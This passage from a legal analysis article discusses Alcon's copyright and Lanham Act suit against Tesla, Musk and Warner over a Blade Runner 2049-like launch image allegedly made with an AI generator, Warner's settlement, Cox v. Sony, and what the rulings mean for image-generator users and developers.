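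Losing this claim probably does little to weaken Alcon's case against Tesla. Employers are liable for copyright infringement by their employees under an older rule called *respondeat superior*, and Judge Wu expressly left Alcon free to rely on that rule. Tesla admits that its employees made the slide.

Musk is in a different position because Tesla's designers work for Tesla, not for him personally. A vicarious claim might have made him liable based on his power to supervise them, even if he knew nothing about an upload. Without that claim, Alcon will have to connect him to the alleged upload in some other way, for example by showing that he ordered it.

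### The claim of false affiliation

Alcon brought its claim of false affiliation, or false endorsement, under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute. It claimed unregistered rights in the title *Blade Runner 2049*, the film's best-known stills, the character K, and combinations of elements that bring the film to mind.

In some ways the trademark claim suited Alcon's grievance better than copyright does, because it would have let Alcon argue directly about the apparent link between its film and Tesla without having to prove that the slide copied protected expression.

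Judge Wu pointed out that Musk had said only "Blade Runner", a name Alcon hadn't alleged it owned as a trademark. He didn't treat this as decisive, because using a similar mark can be enough. He also doubted that the claim could succeed when one side makes films and the other makes cars. The published Ninth Circuit decisions that Alcon cited all involved competitors.

The *Rogers* test was a bigger obstacle, because it required Alcon to show that Musk had explicitly misled people. In an ordinary false-affiliation case, a plaintiff can win if the public is likely to infer an endorsement that doesn't exist. The Ninth Circuit applied *Rogers* strictly in *Brown v. Electronic Arts* (2013), where the football player Jim Brown objected to the use of his likeness in the *Madden NFL* video games.

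Alcon's claim depended on what the launch implied, because nobody on stage said that Alcon had approved any of it. Tesla held the launch at a film studio, thanked Warner, and showed a picture that resembled the film. Alcon relied on *Gordon v. Drape Creative* (2018), in which a company put a YouTube creator's catchphrases about a honey badger on greeting cards. Judge Wu called the two situations "not remotely akin", since Musk had contrasted his presentation with the film.

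Whether a car launch should get the protection of *Rogers* at all is more debatable. The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), holding that it doesn't apply when a defendant uses the mark to identify its own product. That exception wouldn't help Alcon, because Tesla wasn't selling anything under the name Blade Runner. But Alcon could still argue that a sales presentation is advertising, not an expressive work like a Fellini film.

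Alcon barely made this argument. It cited *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a Supreme Court decision on when speech counts as commercial, but Judge Wu wrote that Alcon hadn't explained what role *Bolger* plays in the *Rogers* test. If Alcon appeals this part of the case after final judgment, it should probably concentrate on that point. It didn't have to repeat the claim in later complaints to keep the right to appeal.

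Judge Wu objected more broadly that Alcon was using trademark law to complain about copying. He compared the claim to a copyright foot in a Lanham Act shoe, with blisters "too many and too serious for a comfortable fit". The Supreme Court had warned against using trademark law this way in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), where a company repackaged an out-of-copyright television series about the Second World War and sold it as its own.

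Alcon had also relied on trade dress, the distinctive look of a product or its packaging. A plaintiff must clearly list the elements of its trade dress, and Judge Wu didn't see how anyone could do that for hours of moving pictures. He added in a footnote that people usually regard it as homage when one filmmaker adopts another's striking visual style. That is true of filmmakers, but Musk was promoting Tesla's Cybercab.

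### The 96-page complaint

In April 2025 Judge Wu planned to dismiss most of these claims without letting Alcon try again, but he relented after hearing argument. He also warned Alcon that if it filed another version of its complaint, it should take seriously the defendants' objections under Rule 8, which requires a "short and plain statement of the claim".

The First Amended Complaint had 64 pages, 188 paragraphs and three exhibits. Alcon replaced it with one that had 96 pages, 257 paragraphs, two appendices and 11 exhibits. When the defendants objected, Alcon's lawyer filed a 45-page declaration along with the opposition brief.

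In their new motions, the defendants relied entirely on Rule 8 and asked Judge Wu to reject the complaint for its form. He instead dismissed the claims on their substance, after finding that nothing Alcon had added fixed the earlier problems. Alcon had conceded that a judge may do this on his own initiative.

This was worse for Alcon than a ruling on length alone, which would probably have let it refile the same claims in fewer words. Judge Wu said there was "no chance" that he would have permanently dismissed the case under Rule 8 at that point. But he agreed that Alcon needed "guardrails", as the Daily Journal's *Judge narrows Alcon copyright suit against Musk, Tesla, Warner Bros* (2025) reported. He imposed the 20-page limit and said he would strike any appendix that contained more than lists, so Alcon couldn't move its allegations there.

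The judge was less severe on the copyright claims against Warner. Alcon could ask to bring them back if it found evidence in discovery, such as a contract that let Warner control what Tesla showed.

### Contributory infringement and *Cox v. Sony*

Contributory infringement lasted longer than the other claims against Warner because Warner left it out of its motion in early 2025, not because Judge Wu had found it persuasive. Tesla and Musk, who also faced the claim at that stage, argued only that it would fail if the direct infringement claim did. The direct claim survived, so this one did too. Judge Wu didn't discuss it in September, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World could only infer that it was still pending.

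In exchange for the pause in its part of the case, Warner then promised that if the claim against it survived, it would file an answer rather than a separate motion to dismiss. The promise appears in Alcon Entertainment, Tesla and Warner Bros. Discovery's *Joint Stipulation for Order Setting a Briefing Schedule* (2025).

This made some sense for Warner, which can't be liable for contributing to an infringement that didn't happen. If Tesla and Musk had won, the claim against Warner would have ended at no further cost. All three defendants also had the same law firm, Fish & Richardson, so a shared strategy was natural. But Tesla and Musk lost, and Warner had to answer a claim whose factual basis Judge Wu had already doubted.

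In its early 2025 version of the claim, Alcon alleged that Warner materially contributed to the infringement by supplying the lot, the facilities and the technology, and induced it by encouraging Tesla to use AI to get around the refusal. The part about facilities had support in *Fonovisa*, where the Ninth Circuit also held that providing the site for known infringement could amount to contributory infringement.

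The Supreme Court made that part much harder to win in March 2026, when it decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

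A studio lot has lawful uses. So even if Warner's staff had seen the slide in advance and realised that Tesla would show it, that knowledge and the use of Warner's screens would probably no longer be enough to make Warner liable.

Alcon could try to distinguish *Cox*, which was about a service offered to the general public. Warner had one customer, and senior people there allegedly took a personal interest in getting that customer a particular film. In a separate opinion joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but criticised the majority for needlessly restricting other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. Judge Wu, however, would have had to follow the majority.

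The allegation that Warner encouraged Tesla to make an AI copy would still support a claim after *Cox*, because such encouragement would be inducement. But Judge Wu had found that allegation, among others, unsupported in April 2025. The claim would have been strong if a Warner executive had sent a message suggesting an AI version. Without such evidence, Warner's attempt to get a licence looks more like evidence that it wanted Tesla to act lawfully.

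### The settlement

Alcon and Warner settled after about a year and a half of intermittent talks among the parties. Judge Wu had raised the possibility of settlement at the April 2025 hearing and given the parties 21 days to mediate, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Minute Entry Granting in Part Tesla and Musks MTD* (2025). In May he gave Alcon two more weeks to file its next complaint so that the talks could continue. The parties twice asked for more time to talk that autumn.

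Zazoom's *Blade Runner 2049* (2026), an Italian summary citing The Hollywood Reporter, reported the settlement on November 8, 2026. The companies didn't disclose the terms, but a court filing confirmed that their dispute was over. Alcon's copyright claim against Tesla and Musk continues.

It isn't known whether Warner paid anything. *Cox* must have weakened Alcon's bargaining position, unless discovery had turned up something damaging about Warner. But Warner had reasons to settle even a weak claim, since a trial would have been expensive and its executives might have had to testify about how hard they had worked to please Musk.

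If Warner did pay Alcon to settle, Tesla may ask the court to deduct that amount from any damages it owes. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff collect twice for the same loss, and in *BUC International v. International Yacht Council* (2008), the Eleventh Circuit held that settlements with some defendants should reduce a copyright award against the others. The decision doesn't bind Judge Wu, but it gives Tesla a reason to demand the settlement terms if Alcon wins actual damages.

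Since the settlement, Warner no longer has to answer Alcon's questions as a defendant, but Alcon and Tesla can both subpoena its documents and staff under Rule 45. Alcon may have made Warner's cooperation part of the deal, since Warner's licensing staff may know what Tesla heard about the refusal and when.

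## What the ruling means for people who use image generators

Judge Wu's reasoning about the alleged upload could apply to anyone who gives an image generator someone else's picture, even if they never show the result at a worldwide product launch.

Reason's *Judge Lets Blade Runner 2049 Copyright Suit Against Elon Musk and Tesla* (2026) warned that judges will now be less likely to dismiss suits in which copyright owners only assume that their work was copied. It predicted that owners will therefore bring such suits, even over results that nobody could mistake for the original. Because litigation is expensive, it also expected the ruling to make generative AI more expensive to use and to discourage creative uses.

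Law professor Edward Lee was calmer, writing on his blog, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, that the outcome "was no surprise". That's fair, since the same claim had already survived two rounds of motions in 2025. His view doesn't really contradict Reason's, because a predictable ruling can still have bad effects.

Reason is right about the cost of defending such a suit. Tesla couldn't end the case by explaining that its employees had used a stock photo, and by December 2026 it had been defending itself for more than two years. If its explanation is true, it has spent that time and money fighting a claim about an upload that never happened. But Reason exaggerates how far a copyright owner can take a case based on an assumption.

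### Reasons to read the ruling narrowly

Alcon had an unusually strong basis for alleging copying it hadn't seen. It says it refused Tesla's request for a particular still about five hours before Musk showed a similar picture. A copyright owner who finds a suspicious picture online will usually have no such history with whoever made it, and may not know who that is.

The ruling on Warner also suggests that suspicion alone isn't enough to support a copyright claim. In February, Judge Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California considered Alcon's failure to connect Warner to the alleged upload separately from its claim against Tesla and Musk. A copyright owner therefore needs facts about each defendant it sues.

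Resemblance to the film still matters, if only as a clue that the user uploaded an image from it. If the finished picture looks nothing like the film, the copyright owner will normally have no reason to suspect an upload unless the user posts the source image next to the result, as some people do.

Other rules discourage speculative suits. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence or will probably have it after discovery. The owner of an American work must also register the copyright before suing, and generally can't recover statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before registration. The registration rules will deter many individual artists, but not film studios, which routinely register their films.

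The ruling also isn't binding precedent. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision doesn't bind other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case. Other judges may follow Judge Wu if he persuades them, but his discussion of the upload theory is short and tentative.

Users still face legal risk even though the ruling is not binding. Judges throughout the Ninth Circuit must follow *Sega v. Accolade*, so uploading someone else's picture was already legally risky before February 2026. A lawyer can also quote the ruling in a letter demanding money, which may be enough to make a user without a lawyer pay.

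### How *Ryder v. Cameron* used it

*Ryder v. Cameron* (2026) seems to be the only later decision to cite the ruling, and it wasn't about an image generator. Eric Ryder wrote *KRZ*, a science-fiction story set on Jupiter's moon Europa. He took the project to James Cameron's company Lightstorm in 2000, and Lightstorm turned it down two years later. Ryder eventually sued over the second and third *Avatar* films.

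Ryder's law firm, Kasowitz, makes a claim similar to Alcon's, that Cameron and Lightstorm tried to acquire the rights lawfully, failed, and used his work anyway. A failed request followed by alleged copying may therefore be more common in Hollywood than the narrow reading suggests, although Ryder had nothing like Alcon's five-hour gap between the two.

Ryder argued that notes from Cameron's writers' room were themselves unlawful copies, so he had a claim even if the finished films weren't too similar to his story. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court rejected this because he had identified the films' release in cinemas as the infringement in his complaint, not the creation of the notes. The court contrasted his complaint with Alcon's and called the Alcon case its own earlier decision, so the judge was apparently Wu again.

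This limits the ruling only slightly. A plaintiff has to allege that the copying during creation was itself an infringement, which a competent lawyer can do in a paragraph. The court gave Ryder permission to add that allegation.

The permission also suggests that the theory isn't limited to AI, despite Judge Wu's remarks about "the age of AI". But it wasn't an endorsement, and Ryder may find the theory hard to use. A writer's note about harvesting a life-extending substance from sea animals would record an idea, which anyone may copy, so Ryder would need notes that reproduced his protected expression. A film's copyright owner wouldn't have this problem if someone had uploaded a whole still from the film.

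### Someone who uploads a film still

Suppose someone making a poster for a club night finds the still of K online, uploads it to a generator and asks for something similar. On Judge Wu's reasoning, Alcon could sue over the upload alone, as a violation of its reproduction right, even if the poster looked quite different from the still. If the poster took enough protected expression from the film, Alcon could also sue over the poster as an unlicensed adaptation and over its public display.

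To sue over the upload, Alcon would have to plead it as a separate infringement and give facts suggesting that this person did it. Those facts could include an earlier request for the still, a post boasting about how the user made the poster, or a half-erased shape where K's flying car used to be.

The user could still argue that the copying was trivial or was fair use. But even a user with a good defence might have to pay for a year or more of litigation before a judge considered it.

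Someone who uploads the still out of curiosity and never shares the result has a better fair use argument than Tesla. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could record television programmes at home to watch later, partly because the recording was private and non-commercial and the studios hadn't shown that it harmed them. Uploading a still isn't quite the same, because it sends a copy to another company's server. But the copyright owner would be very unlikely to find out.

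### Someone who names the film in a prompt

A user who types "K from *Blade Runner 2049* looking at ruined Las Vegas" doesn't copy any of the film's images. Copyright doesn't protect titles, short phrases or ideas, and a brief description of a scene conveys little more than an idea. Alcon's theory about uploads wouldn't apply to this user, so Alcon would have to sue over the finished picture and identify the protected elements in it.

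The prompt would still be damaging evidence, because it would show that the user had the film in mind and make it very hard to argue that the resemblance was a coincidence. It wouldn't settle the case, because the picture might share only orange light and a long coat with the film.

A user's risk of infringing depends largely on how the generator was trained, which the user doesn't control. If the developer trained it on publicity stills, it might produce an image very close to one of them. A user who had never seen that still might not notice the resemblance, but could be liable anyway. If the user types only "man in a long coat, ruined city, orange haze" and gets K, the film's main character, it is less clear who has copied the film, because the developer trained the model on the film and the user didn't ask for it.

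Reason's objection is strongest in cases like these. A copyright owner often can't tell from a finished picture whether the user uploaded a still or typed a sentence. If the owner has other suspicious facts, it can allege an upload, and the user can't get the claim dismissed just by denying it. A saved prompt history would help once the parties exchange evidence, but by then the user will already have paid for a lawyer.

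### Someone who edits a licensed stock photo

Someone who starts with a licensed stock photo and never opens anything from the film, as Tesla says its employees did, hasn't made an exact copy of the film. A claim that they uploaded an image from it should therefore fail once the evidence is in. The copyright owner could still sue over the finished picture, but it would have to plead that the user knew the film and that the edits, or the stock photo itself, reproduced protected parts of it.

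The edits therefore matter more than the licence. It will be hard to argue that a user who only brightens a photo of ruins has copied *Blade Runner 2049*, but much easier if the user adds a crop-haired man in a long coat and turns the sky orange. A user who adds the man by typing a description into editing software is in much the same position as someone who typed a prompt into an image generator.

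Licensing a photo also creates another possible plaintiff. The photographer or stock agency could sue if the user went beyond the licence, for example by using a photo licensed only for news articles in an advertisement. That claim would depend on the licence terms and the user's breach of them, so *Blade Runner* would be irrelevant. A stock agency may have promised to cover its customer's losses if the photo infringes, but such promises usually exclude problems caused by the customer's own changes.

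A user with good records might get out of a lawsuit sooner than Tesla has. Under Rule 56, a defendant can ask for summary judgment early, using a licence receipt and a layered working file as evidence. The judge can delay ruling while the plaintiff looks for its own evidence, but could limit that search if the only question is what went into one picture.

### Suing the user or the developer

All three of these people are users, and Alcon has sued Tesla and Musk as users too. It accuses them of putting material from its film into an already trained image generator to get a picture, not of training an AI model on the film.

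Musk's AI company xAI isn't a defendant, although Judge Wu mentioned its Grok generator. Alcon's original complaint, as quoted by Reason, alleged that the defendants "or the image generation tool that they used" had infringed, but Alcon never sued the maker of any tool. It would have had trouble choosing one, because it didn't know which tool produced the slide.

Copyright owners have sued AI developers more often than users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 suits on August 29, 2026, including Alcon's, although Alcon isn't suing Tesla over AI that Tesla built. The map is meant to cover suits against AI companies, so it can't show whether Reason was right that more users would face lawsuits.

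Many of the suits against developers, such as Getty's against Stability AI, concern the copying of works to train models. An ordinary user takes no part in that copying and shouldn't be liable for it. Responsibility for a generator's images is harder to assign. Midjourney, which Disney has sued, argues that its platform only helps to create images at its users' direction, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If a court accepts this, the user becomes the obvious person to sue over an infringing image, though a court could also hold both the user and the company responsible.

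The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* may push owners further in that direction. In October 2025, a judge let music publishers pursue claims that Anthropic knowingly let its Claude model give users copyrighted lyrics and benefited financially, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Five months later, the Court held in *Cox* that knowledge alone is not enough for contributory infringement. The legal news service MLex expects the decision could affect other cases about infringing chatbot outputs. Within about three months, lower courts had applied *Cox* to disputes involving the chip maker Nvidia and the social network X, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026).

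Because an image generator has plenty of lawful uses, a copyright owner who accuses its developer of contributing to a customer's infringement will probably have to show that the developer encouraged it. To bring such a claim against xAI, Alcon would first need evidence that Tesla used Grok. *Cox* doesn't protect a developer from claims over copies it made itself, so owners can still sue over training. It also doesn't protect the customer, who is liable as a direct infringer if the upload or the generated picture infringes.

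Most people who use image generators aren't worth suing. Alcon's suit makes financial sense because the user it accuses is a very rich company that showed the picture to a huge audience. If a studio objected to a club's AI-generated poster, it would more likely send a takedown notice to the website displaying it than sue the club.
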